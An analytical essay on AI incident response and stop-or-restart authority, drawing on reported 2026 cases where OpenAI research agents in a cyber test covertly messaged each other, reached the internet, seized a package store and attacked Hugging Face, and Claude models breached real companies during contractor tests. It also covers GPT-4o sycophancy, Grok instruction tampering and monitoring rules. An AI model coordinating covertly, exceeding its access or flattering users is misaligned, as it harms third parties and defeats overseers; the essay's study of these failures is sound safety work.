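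Robinson wants AI companies to be run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. In the WBOI interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gives the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box, a mistake that other safeguards prevent from causing a crash. He argues that AI companies have far less of this protection, even though an irreversible loss of control over AI could do much more harm than a meltdown.

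Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports a call for two changes. AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields, and before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to make sure that models choose safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary.

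Robinson mostly blames culture, but NASA, BP and Boeing all had accidents despite having experienced safety engineers. A nuclear engineer whose bonus depends on the next launch would be in much the same position as Boeing's employees, so it matters whom OpenAI's head of safety reports to. The Columbia board warned that redundancy also has risks, because extra layers of protection make a system more complex and can cause failures of their own.

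The case for iterative deployment is that nobody can foresee every way a new system will go wrong. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that gradual releases let the company and society learn while the stakes are still fairly low. Users try things that no tester has thought of, and a company that waits for perfect safeguards may prepare for the wrong problems. Robinson accepts that the approach worked well for chatbots but thinks it stopped being adequate once companies had agents that take actions in the world.

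Nuclear power and aviation also learned by trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that their methods came from hundreds of incidents that killed thousands of people. Investigators could work out from the wreckage which part had failed, and engineers could then protect every similar aircraft against that failure. AI companies have no comparable record, so they can't yet tell which checks from other industries would prevent their own worst accidents. Some of AI's dangers also have no equivalent in those industries. Inspecting a fuel tank doesn't change how it works, but The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports Robinson's warning that models are getting better at detecting tests and may act differently afterwards.

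The lack of an accident record is not a reason to delay a safety programme until accidents happen. The Navy began its nuclear safety programme with its first nuclear-powered ship, the Nautilus, before it had any reactor accidents of its own. It could rely on well-understood physics, which AI companies can't. It also ran a full-size prototype of the reactor on land in Idaho before the submarine went to sea, so it too learned in stages, starting where a failure would be easier to contain. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release, so the company's early stages don't yet offer the same protection.

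## What happened when AI teams met situations their rules did not cover?

A team at OpenAI saw an agent misbehaving more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents were in internal training and tests, but the staff working with them had to decide, as a team running a product would, whether to stop, whom to tell and when to start again. OpenAI reconstructed those decisions in a technical report published on 26 August 2026.

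### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

The main model behind the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In a test called ExploitGym, agents had to find and exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards off so that OpenAI could measure their abilities. OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone and offline, but during training and testing, agents began leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and some agents reached the internet.

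Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using this message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team it was, whom it told or whether it could have stopped the work. The agents had clearly broken a rule, but there seems to have been no rule for what staff should do when they found out. They may have seen the behaviour as one more fault to fix, since models in training often find shortcuts that nobody intended.

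On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route to other machines. Even so, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps hacking looked like a sign that the test was working, since agents in ExploitGym were supposed to hack. Security staff normally look for an intruder, and there wasn't one. A specialist in how models misbehave might have worried more that agents with separate tasks were helping each other.

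It is also unclear who made the decision on 27 June. If the on-call staff had the authority to order a stop, they chose not to use it. If a research manager had that authority, the manager may have heard the advice without the facts behind it.

The agents' activity then overloaded the software store, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence of an administrator-level takeover. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version of the store online, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

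By then, the team in May and the responders in June had both seen the message board. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware that the board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. Those leaders were dealing with compromised software, while other staff had the information that would have suggested a larger problem.

All the repairs OpenAI lists are to the software. The company doesn't say who approved the restart, or whether anyone first had to explain why the agents had taken over the store. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. Giving someone the authority to approve a restart adds little protection if the only condition for restarting is that the equipment works again.

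The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. Another security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the next day that the agents were responsible, and it stopped ExploitGym. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but six days later it found another version still running and shut it down. A company can't fully use its authority to stop a system unless it knows everywhere the system is running.

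Critics asked whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework should have stopped the work. Tyler Johnson, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading of the framework, the models had reached its Critical level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this, and later said Astra was its first model at that level. Either way, a policy on model safeguards would have been little help to someone on call who had to respond to a strange alarm while a test was still running.

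### OpenAI centralises its response

OpenAI concluded that agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of a safety incident or a security incident. It plans to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident response plan. The procedure has four parts:

- a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, with a set response for each level of severity
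- a route for those reports, whether they come from an employee or from monitoring software
- a clearer list of the safety, security and other teams that have to take part
- decision rights, so that people know who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart

This procedure would have required the team that saw the message board in May to report it. On 27 June, the responders would have had to consult people who study model behaviour, and someone with defined authority to decide would have considered their advice.

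The plan still depends on the front line to notice a problem, and a list of behaviours based on this incident will work best for similar ones.

Monitoring software could make some of those reports automatically. OpenAI had software that read the written reasoning of many of its models, but hadn't run it on these tests. The company has since extended the monitoring and connected it to a paging system. It expects responders to pause the work after the most severe alerts unless they can quickly rule out a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

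That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran this check after it knew what the agents had done and had improved its monitoring techniques by studying them. An alert had also reached the right kind of people on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but the test continued. The new instructions on when to pause may therefore matter more than the extra alerts.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

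Before release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it, and therefore no rule that could block the update.

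In this case the warning did reach the people who could act on it. They considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but decided the favourable measurements counted for more. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, but doesn't identify who made it.

A larger trial would probably not have helped. People tend to enjoy agreeable answers, and OpenAI judged the trial partly by how often users gave a thumbs-up. The update had also added thumbs-up ratings to the model's training signals, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the same kind of feedback that had helped make it sycophantic. A staged release has the same weakness when the fault is something users like.

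The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule its testers. The hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li found the opposite problem, in which managers overruled a useful test. That test measured something closely related to what the firms wanted, whereas OpenAI's tests left out the behaviour that caused the trouble. People's judgement is more valuable when nobody has tested the thing they are worried about.

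It's hard to say how much weight testers' vague unease deserves, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers are uneasy about 8 of those 10 and about 36 of the 90 harmless ones. They would then be uneasy about 44 updates, of which only 8, or 18%, are harmful. Blocking all 44 would hold back 36 harmless updates, but testing them for a few more days might not be much of a burden.

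OpenAI changed its release rules in response. It said it would formally treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them exactly and the user trials look good. It also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, add tests for sycophancy, and let some volunteers try certain models early. The testers' opinions should now count for more, but OpenAI did not say a tester could stop a release.

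### A change that bypassed review

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that early on 14 May someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. It said the change broke company policy and bypassed the review process for such changes.

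Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes a similar case from that February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval.

Unlike the OpenAI staff, xAI already had a rule for this situation, which required changes to the instructions to be reviewed. If the company's account is right, the rule failed because one person could change a public product without the reviewers' agreement. The same thing had apparently happened in February, three months earlier, so whatever xAI did afterward was not enough.

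The company promised more checks on changes to the instructions, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. It also began to publish Grok's instructions so that the public could comment on them. Newsday found instructions for Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media. Publication lets outsiders criticise bad instructions that reviewers approve. But readers can't confirm that Grok is using the published text, and publication doesn't prevent an employee from making another change.

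Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI said it had thoroughly investigated the change and reversed it. The statement leaves out who made the change, how they avoided review and who has the right to approve changes. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether a junior employee exploited a technical gap or a senior one was used to skipping the process. A technical lock would stop the junior employee but might do little to stop a senior one who could order somebody to open it.

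### A test that a contractor ran

Anthropic discovered its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In a post on 30 July 2026, Anthropic said it began reviewing records of its cyber tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

The models had been taking part in exercises run by the contractor Irregular, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Each exercise gave the model a fictional target and a piece of hidden data to find. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and Anthropic said neither it nor Irregular had known. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain, and the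 model took data from the company behind it.

The prompt included the statement "You have no internet access" but no instructions for what to do if the models found that they did have access, and it set no limits on where they could look. The models were therefore the first to encounter the new situation, and no person was watching who could have helped them.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised the systems were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the situation. Claude Mythos 5 had strong evidence that it was on the real internet but kept insisting it was in a simulation. Anthropic now tells its partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

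Both companies could have checked the connection, but splitting the work made it easy for each to rely on the other to do it. Press reports quote two explanations from Anthropic: a "misconfiguration" (Help Net Security) and a "misunderstanding" with its partner (ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*). A misconfiguration could be one engineer's mistake, which a technical check would catch, but a misunderstanding suggests that the companies had not agreed on what the environment should be, in which case the engineer may have set it up as intended.

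Anthropic accepts part of the responsibility in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent months strengthening its own security and monitoring, but this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

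A small random sample of runs would probably have missed the problem. The first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000. If Anthropic had checked a random 2% of all the runs, it would have had about an 11% chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models until it had written new rules for the organisations that run the tests. Under these rules, partners should confirm before every evaluation that the environment is closed, check that the task has a solution, and monitor each run live so they can end it if it goes out of bounds. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally. Here a central team sets rules for a front-line team in another company, and so far Anthropic has described only asking partners to commit to them. To know whether partners comply, it would need to inspect their environments or records.

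### Knowledge, authority and escalation

The four cases all involved a situation that the company was not ready for, but the missing piece was different each time.

| Case | Did people notice in time? | Could someone have stopped it? | Did the warning reach those who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Yes, in May and June | Probably, though it's unclear who | Not the leaders handling the July repair |
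| GPT-4o, 2025 | Partly, as a vague unease | Yes, but not the testers themselves | Yes, and they launched anyway |
| Grok, 2025 | xAI doesn't say | The reviewers, if they had seen the change | No, because the change bypassed them |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | No | Yes, and it did so within a day of looking | Nobody had a warning to pass on |

A remedy for one of these failures may not help with another. OpenAI's central response plan addresses the failure to escalate in June and July 2026, but it would not have prevented the sycophantic update, because the decision-makers had already heard the testers' concern. Anthropic's staff could stop their tests without permission but didn't know that something was wrong, which they could have learned from live monitoring. More monitoring would not have given xAI's reviewers control over a change they never received.

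People can also have the authority to act but lack the knowledge they need. On 27 June, security responders knew what the agents were doing and may have had the authority to stop them, but they apparently didn't recognise what the behaviour meant. Bringing in an alignment researcher might have changed their advice, but giving them more authority would not have.

People who receive too many warnings can also dismiss correct ones. In spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one that its software flagged. In April it froze changes for about a month and had each repaired environment certified again before use. The review flagged more than a tenth of the environments, but Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes rejected accurate warnings as false alarms.

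### Hindsight and the companies' own accounts

It is fairer to judge the advice of 27 June by what the responders knew at the time than by the attack of 11 July. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alarms came to nothing, but even a small risk could have justified stopping. Suppose a day's pause would have cost OpenAI $50,000 and an attack on another company would have cost $20 million. A pause would then be worthwhile if more than one such alarm in 400 led to an attack. The responders didn't have to predict the break-in at Hugging Face to justify a pause, as long as they thought that agents moving through the network carried a risk of that size.

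OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of whether it should have responded sooner. In its technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they should have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded more bluntly that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them, but it drew on the same technical report.

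Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly checked the most important decisions. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated the agents' behaviour, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June or the repairs of 5 July. OpenAI, which made the mistakes, is the only source for those earlier events.

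Companies can also be sincere but wrong about causes. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September, it withdrew part of this explanation after re-running the models with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic still thinks a properly closed environment would have prevented the incidents, so both explanations may be partly right, but under the second, retraining the models is also a remedy.

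Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, and the company found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering material for an independent review by METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

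Other cases may still be unknown. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the hijackings until Reuters made them public.

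## Who should decide when no rule fits?

When an AI agent does something its rules don't cover, somebody has to decide what to do, often within minutes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that every organisation could prepare for such moments, because he thought some technologies need strict central control and local freedom at the same time.

### Perrow's dilemma

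Perrow's argument depends on two properties of a system, tight coupling and complexity. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and there is little slack to absorb a mistake. Operators have no time to debate, so they need central control and practised responses. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately see. Operators then need freedom to investigate and improvise, because nobody at the centre has foreseen the problem.

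A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if two departments' plans unexpectedly clash, they can usually sort it out next week. A nuclear power plant doesn't have that slack. In 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Another instrument suggested that the cooling system was filling up with water, which they had been trained to prevent. They cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor's core melted.

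The operators' training made things worse, but a plant can't let its staff experiment freely with a reactor either. Perrow thought no organisation could be centralised and decentralised enough at once, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power.

An AI agent can also have both properties. The retailer's refund agent pays within seconds, and its fraud scores may affect another team's software in ways neither team expects. The on-call engineer has to act before any committee can meet, but may see only one of the systems involved.

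### Authority on an aircraft carrier

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described a workplace that seemed to cope with both demands. They followed two American aircraft carriers through training and across the Pacific. The crews launched and landed jets on a crowded, moving deck, although many sailors were inexperienced and almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months.

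The researchers found that authority on a carrier depended on the task, despite the steep formal hierarchy. Officers from many units planned the next day's flights by arguing with each other, and a superior settled the matter only when they couldn't agree. On the flight deck, where events moved too fast for appeals up the chain of command, even the lowest-ranking sailor had the authority and the duty to suspend flights in dangerous circumstances. Superiors might criticise the decision later, but they didn't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right.

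This freedom depended on constant training and on many people watching the same work. Before each landing, the crew has to set four engines that control the cables that catch the aircraft, and up to a dozen people may be listening. Rochlin and colleagues reported that Enterprise had completed 250,000 such landings, with about a million settings, and had no record of a wrong setting that caused the loss of an aircraft. When one carrier lost two weeks of training to save money, the risks to its crew and equipment visibly increased. A new engineer who is given only a pager and the right to stop an AI system has the crew's authority without its preparation.

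Researchers call workplaces like this high-reliability organisations. Later work on them developed the principle that decisions should move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. In a new situation, it may be hard to tell who that is. The security responders at OpenAI in June 2026 knew a great deal about intruders, but the agents' behaviour required different expertise.

The carrier study is also limited as evidence. Like the Columbia board, the researchers chose their examples from organisations that seemed to succeed. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the early research covered parts of larger organisations, which may not represent the whole. Flight operations, for example, are only one of a carrier's jobs. The crew are also in physical danger if something goes wrong, while an engineer who overlooks a faulty refund agent is not.

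The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned whether a good record proves reliability. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault made the alarm sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his lights.

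Sagan argued that extra safeguards can themselves cause accidents, and that organisations tend to hide near-accidents instead of learning from them. A clean record may therefore be partly due to luck. In his example, people on the spot stopped the operation, so it doesn't weaken the case for letting them do so.

### Fixed roles, improvised work

Fire services deal with Perrow's dilemma by specifying who does which job while leaving much of the work unspecified. American agencies developed the incident command system after the California wildfires of 1970, when fire departments had trouble working together. One person commands the incident, and others may take charge of operations, planning, logistics and finance. At a small fire, the commander does all of these jobs. As the fire grows, the commander assigns more of them to other people, and can hand over command when someone more qualified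 arrives.

The commander sets objectives, such as keeping the fire west of a road, and crews adapt their methods to what they find. A crew may break through a wall even if no plan calls for it, but it has to tell the commander, because another crew may be working on the other side. These fixed roles let people who have never met improvise while keeping track of each other.

Google's engineers adapted this system for software failures. At the retailer, the on-call engineer could lead the response to a strange refund pattern until a more experienced colleague took over. Someone else would handle messages to customers, and a specialist in model behaviour would join if the agent seemed to be pursuing an unintended goal. Everyone would know who was making the decisions, and the engineer wouldn't need expertise in every area.

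The system works less well if people haven't practised it together. Many responders to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 had little experience with incident command, and different levels of government set up competing command structures. A company that assigns these roles for the first time during its worst AI incident could have the same problem.

### Local decisions in the Great Recession

The carrier and fire examples come from a few organisations, whereas *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) compared thousands of firms and factories during the 2008 financial crisis and the recession that followed. Like a new kind of AI failure, the crisis created conditions that managers' existing plans didn't fit. Central control might have worked better because local managers resist closures and layoffs, or local control might have worked better because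 those managers could see what was changing.

The researchers used two surveys. One covered medium-sized manufacturers in ten countries, mostly interviewed in 2006, and the sales comparison included 1,330 of them. The other was an American census survey, and the main comparison used about 8,800 factories from it. Both measured how much factory managers could decide on investment, hiring, new products and marketing without head office.

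In industries whose exports fell, sales at the more decentralised firms in the international survey shrank by 8.2% a year, compared with 11.8% at the more centralised ones. The gap was similar among the American factories, at 3.5 percentage points. Sales growth barely differed where exports held up, and the gap elsewhere closed after roughly five years. Aghion and colleagues also found that decentralised factories did relatively better in industries where manufacturers had started adding and dropping products faster. This fits the idea that local knowledge is more valuable when conditions change quickly.

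Firms did not choose their structures at random, so some other difference could explain part of the result. But the researchers measured decentralisation as it stood before the crisis, compared factories within the same company, and found no similar gap in earlier years. They expect decentralisation to be the wrong choice in many environments.

Sales and profits are poor measures of safety, however. A factory manager who launches an unpopular product finds out within months and can withdraw it. Suppose another manager saves $150,000 a year by skipping inspections, which creates a 1 in 500 annual chance of a $100 million disaster. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so skipping the inspections is a bad decision. Yet over three years, more than 99% of factories that did this would have no disaster and would report higher profits. The recession study supports giving local teams room to adapt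 their products, but it isn't evidence that they would manage rare, severe risks well.

### The pilot's emergency power

Aviation gives one person on board very wide authority for a short time. Under the US regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command has the final say over how the aircraft is operated. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general flight rules in Part 91, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report if it requests one.

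In January 2009, a flight from New York lost nearly all thrust in both engines after hitting geese at about 2,800 feet. The checklist for losing both engines was written for a much higher altitude, and the crew had time for only part of it. Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit long before its place in the checklist, which kept electricity available, and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The crew of the aircraft that crashed near Halifax had also faced an emergency that didn't fit the checklist, though they probably couldn't have saved the aircraft.

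A pilot's power to break rules in an emergency has safeguards that an engineer's might lack. Pilots train for emergencies and share the danger with their passengers, so they have little reason to take risks to meet a deadline. They also can't stop in mid-air to wait for advice, whereas an engineer can usually pause an AI system and so has much less need to break a safety rule to keep it running. For most AI products, it makes more sense to give everyone nearby the power to stop the system than the power to break its safety rules.

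### Why people hesitate to stop work

Many dangerous industries already have stop-work policies, but workers don't always use them. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) summarise earlier focus groups in which workers explained why they held back. Some feared how colleagues would react. Others disagreed about the danger, doubted that anyone would believe them, or worried about their jobs. A written policy gave workers something to point to, and support from managers and teammates made stopping easier.

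Such a policy can also backfire. Companies often make workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, and after an accident managers can use the pledge against anyone who didn't stop. Some courses that train people to speak up made participants more willing to challenge a superior in exercises, but the wider programmes that included this training had not been shown to improve safety.

Havinga and colleagues studied a water company where workers commonly stopped jobs. One of the researchers spent three months there and accompanied six maintenance crews. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half the jobs he observed. They told the dispatcher what the job needed, such as a bigger crew or different tools, and nobody asked them to justify the decision. Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because they were tired and weren't punished for it.

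Written procedures had much less influence. The researcher saw a checklist requirement lead a crew to stop only once, when a job inside a railway corridor turned out to need a railway observer. Crews ignored other requirements they considered impossible to meet, since the next crew would face the same problem. They were also more reluctant to stop if customers had no water or no replacement crew was available.

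Most of these stops were about getting the job done well, so the study doesn't show that the same workers would halt a dangerous job under heavy pressure. It does suggest that giving people somewhere else to send the work makes stopping easier. If the retailer's engineer can switch refund claims to a queue for human staff, stopping the agent only slows refunds, so the engineer will want much less certainty about the danger than if stopping it meant no refunds at all.

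### Many people to stop, few to restart

Because people hesitate, it helps to give many of them the right to stop a system. Suppose five people work near the refund agent, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous fault and acting on it. If any of them may stop the agent, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

By the same arithmetic, letting any of the five restart the agent makes a wrong restart more likely. Suppose the fault is still there after the halt, and each person has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the agent is safe. If any of them may restart it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% if only one person may. These figures assume that people judge independently. Colleagues who talk to each other tend to make the same mistake, which makes both effects smaller.

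There are other reasons to give restart authority to the central safety team. Once the system has stopped, that team usually has time to check whether another product has the same fault. The front-line team faces complaints and a growing backlog, so it has a stronger reason to accept a quick explanation. After OpenAI's experience in July 2026, the person approving a restart should ask for the cause of the problem and evidence that the repair addresses it, as well as confirmation that the equipment works.

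The central team also has to be available. If only a weekly committee can approve a restart, a stop that needed only ten minutes could last six days, and engineers will learn not to use their authority to stop the system. The retailer would need someone from the central team on call who is authorised to approve a restart at night.

### How likely must the harm be?

Stopping can make sense even when harm is unlikely, as with OpenAI's alarm in June. If a one-day halt costs $50,000 and would prevent $10 million of harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of that harm is above 0.5%. If the halt would prevent only half the harm, because some of the damage has already happened, the threshold rises to 1%.

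Nobody on call can tell a 0.4% chance from a 0.6% chance, so the calculation is more useful for writing guidance in advance, such as "stop if you can't explain why the agent is contacting an unknown address". It also shows how many false alarms a sensible company should expect. If every halt happened exactly at the 0.5% threshold, 199 out of 200 would be unnecessary.

That makes false alarms a serious objection to wide stop authority. Two hundred halts would cost $10 million, as much as the harm they prevented, and staff who have seen 199 false alarms may not take the next one seriously. But punishing people for false alarms would be a mistake, because an engineer who expects a reprimand for an unnecessary halt and little personal blame for a disaster will wait until the danger is much more likely than 0.5%. The carriers avoid this by reviewing the decision without punishing honest errors.

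A better remedy is to make halts shorter. Suppose an alert has a 0.3% chance of being real. Ignoring it has an expected cost of $30,000, which is less than the $50,000 cost of a full day's halt. But if half an hour is enough to find out whether the danger is real, the company can pause for that long, at a cost of about $1,040, and extend the halt only when it is. This costs about $1,200 on average, far less than either alternative.

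People may also misuse the power to stop a system. A manager could halt a rival team's product before a launch, or an attacker could imitate dangerous behaviour to get a service shut down. Recording who stopped what, and why, makes repeated abuse easier to spot. A company can also limit each person's power to particular systems. It should be slow to withdraw that power from someone who has stopped a system several times, because that person may be working on the most dangerous one.

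Halting can itself cause harm. The water crews disliked leaving a job after digging a hole because somebody could get hurt in it. A refund agent that stops after sending a payment but before recording it may pay again when it restarts. If an AI system helps to dispatch ambulances, people could die if it is switched off without a replacement. Suppose the halt in the earlier example has a 0.2% chance of causing a separate $10 million loss. That adds $20,000 to the halt's expected cost and raises the threshold from 0.5% to 0.7%.

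Engineers should therefore decide beforehand what "stopped" means for each system. The refund agent could finish recording any payment it has sent, accept no new claims and pass unfinished claims to staff. The ambulance service could return to a manual procedure that dispatchers practise every month. If an attacker may control the agent, letting it finish its work is unsafe, so the engineer needs a second switch that cuts its access immediately.

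### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI changed what happens when staff are unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the procedure. Software inspects a model's internal activity and passes possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

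This rule requires anyone who wants to continue a training run to show that the alert is false, rather than requiring anyone who wants to stop it to convince others that it is dangerous. If it's unclear whether the alert is false, the run pauses. Under this rule, the responders who saw no need to stop the test in June would have had to rule out the danger before continuing.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the procedure calls for teams to pause the run immediately once the 30 minutes are up. OpenAI's own wording, that teams are "expected to" pause, is slightly weaker. The rule still depends on people pausing the run, and OpenAI does not say in its post that the software will stop the run if they don't.

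OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. This period comes before the teams' own 30 minutes, so the activity could continue for an hour if both run in full. That is a long time for software, and OpenAI says that safeguards need to operate at the speed of the agents.

Pausing before investigating would close part of this gap. With the figures above, a half-hour pause is worthwhile if the chance of a $10 million loss during that half hour is greater than about 1 in 10,000. A large training run may cost far more to interrupt than a refund agent, and OpenAI hasn't published its costs or its rate of false alarms. For the most serious alerts, though, letting the activity continue would be justified only if the danger were very small.

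The monitoring covers all use of Astra with tools. It also covers reinforcement learning and evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Paging the research team along with others brings in people who understand the experiment, but they may also want it to continue. OpenAI doesn't say who decides if the research team calls an alert false and the security team disagrees. A simple solution would be to require every team to agree before the activity continues.

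The post says less about restarting work after one of these pauses. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume. Some work restarted under new controls, other projects needed further changes, and safety research got priority in moving to the more secure systems. This took weeks, but it let the company restart some work without treating all of it as equally safe.

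### From an exception to a rule

Stopping work is only a temporary answer, and sometimes the company has to let it continue in a way the current rule forbids. Suppose the courier's computers fail for several days. The refund agent may pay for a lost parcel only if the courier's records confirm the loss, so it refuses every claim. The support manager wants staff to approve these refunds from other evidence. Because this would loosen a safety limit, the manager asks the central team's on-call member, who allows refunds of up to $200 for customers with at least a year of orders.

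The exception should expire automatically, perhaps after seven days. Otherwise the staff may still be using it months after the courier's records have returned, as the sort of local habit that Snook called practical drift. If the courier needs longer, the manager can ask for another week but has to explain why.

The on-call member also writes down the reason while the facts are fresh. They would name the rule, explain that the courier's records were unavailable, list the evidence that staff accepted instead, and state what would end the exception early. A note such as "urgent customer issue" would be useless to a reviewer. The retailer's report should go to the central team automatically, whereas the aviation authority has to request the pilot's, because the central team can't ask about an exception it has never heard of.

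Within the week, the central team reviews what happened. Suppose staff paid 60 claims and the courier's restored records show that two of the parcels had arrived. The team might accept this error rate and write a permanent rule for any courier failure that lasts more than a day. That rule would go through the same testing and later revision as any other. The team would also check whether other products depend on the same records. If the failure seems unlikely to recur, the team can instead keep the note and let the exception lapse.

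One successful exception is weak evidence for a permanent rule, since the first week may have been lucky. On the carriers, Rochlin and colleagues found that crews generally kept to proven methods until some unit had demonstrated and documented an improvement. They called the Navy's written guidelines "the book of historical errors" because the guidelines ruled out actions that had gone wrong before but contained little advice on doing the job well. The retailer's rule book will have the same limitation, so the next on-call engineer will still need authority to stop the agent when something happens that the rules don't cover.

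## Does one named safety owner work better than shared responsibility?

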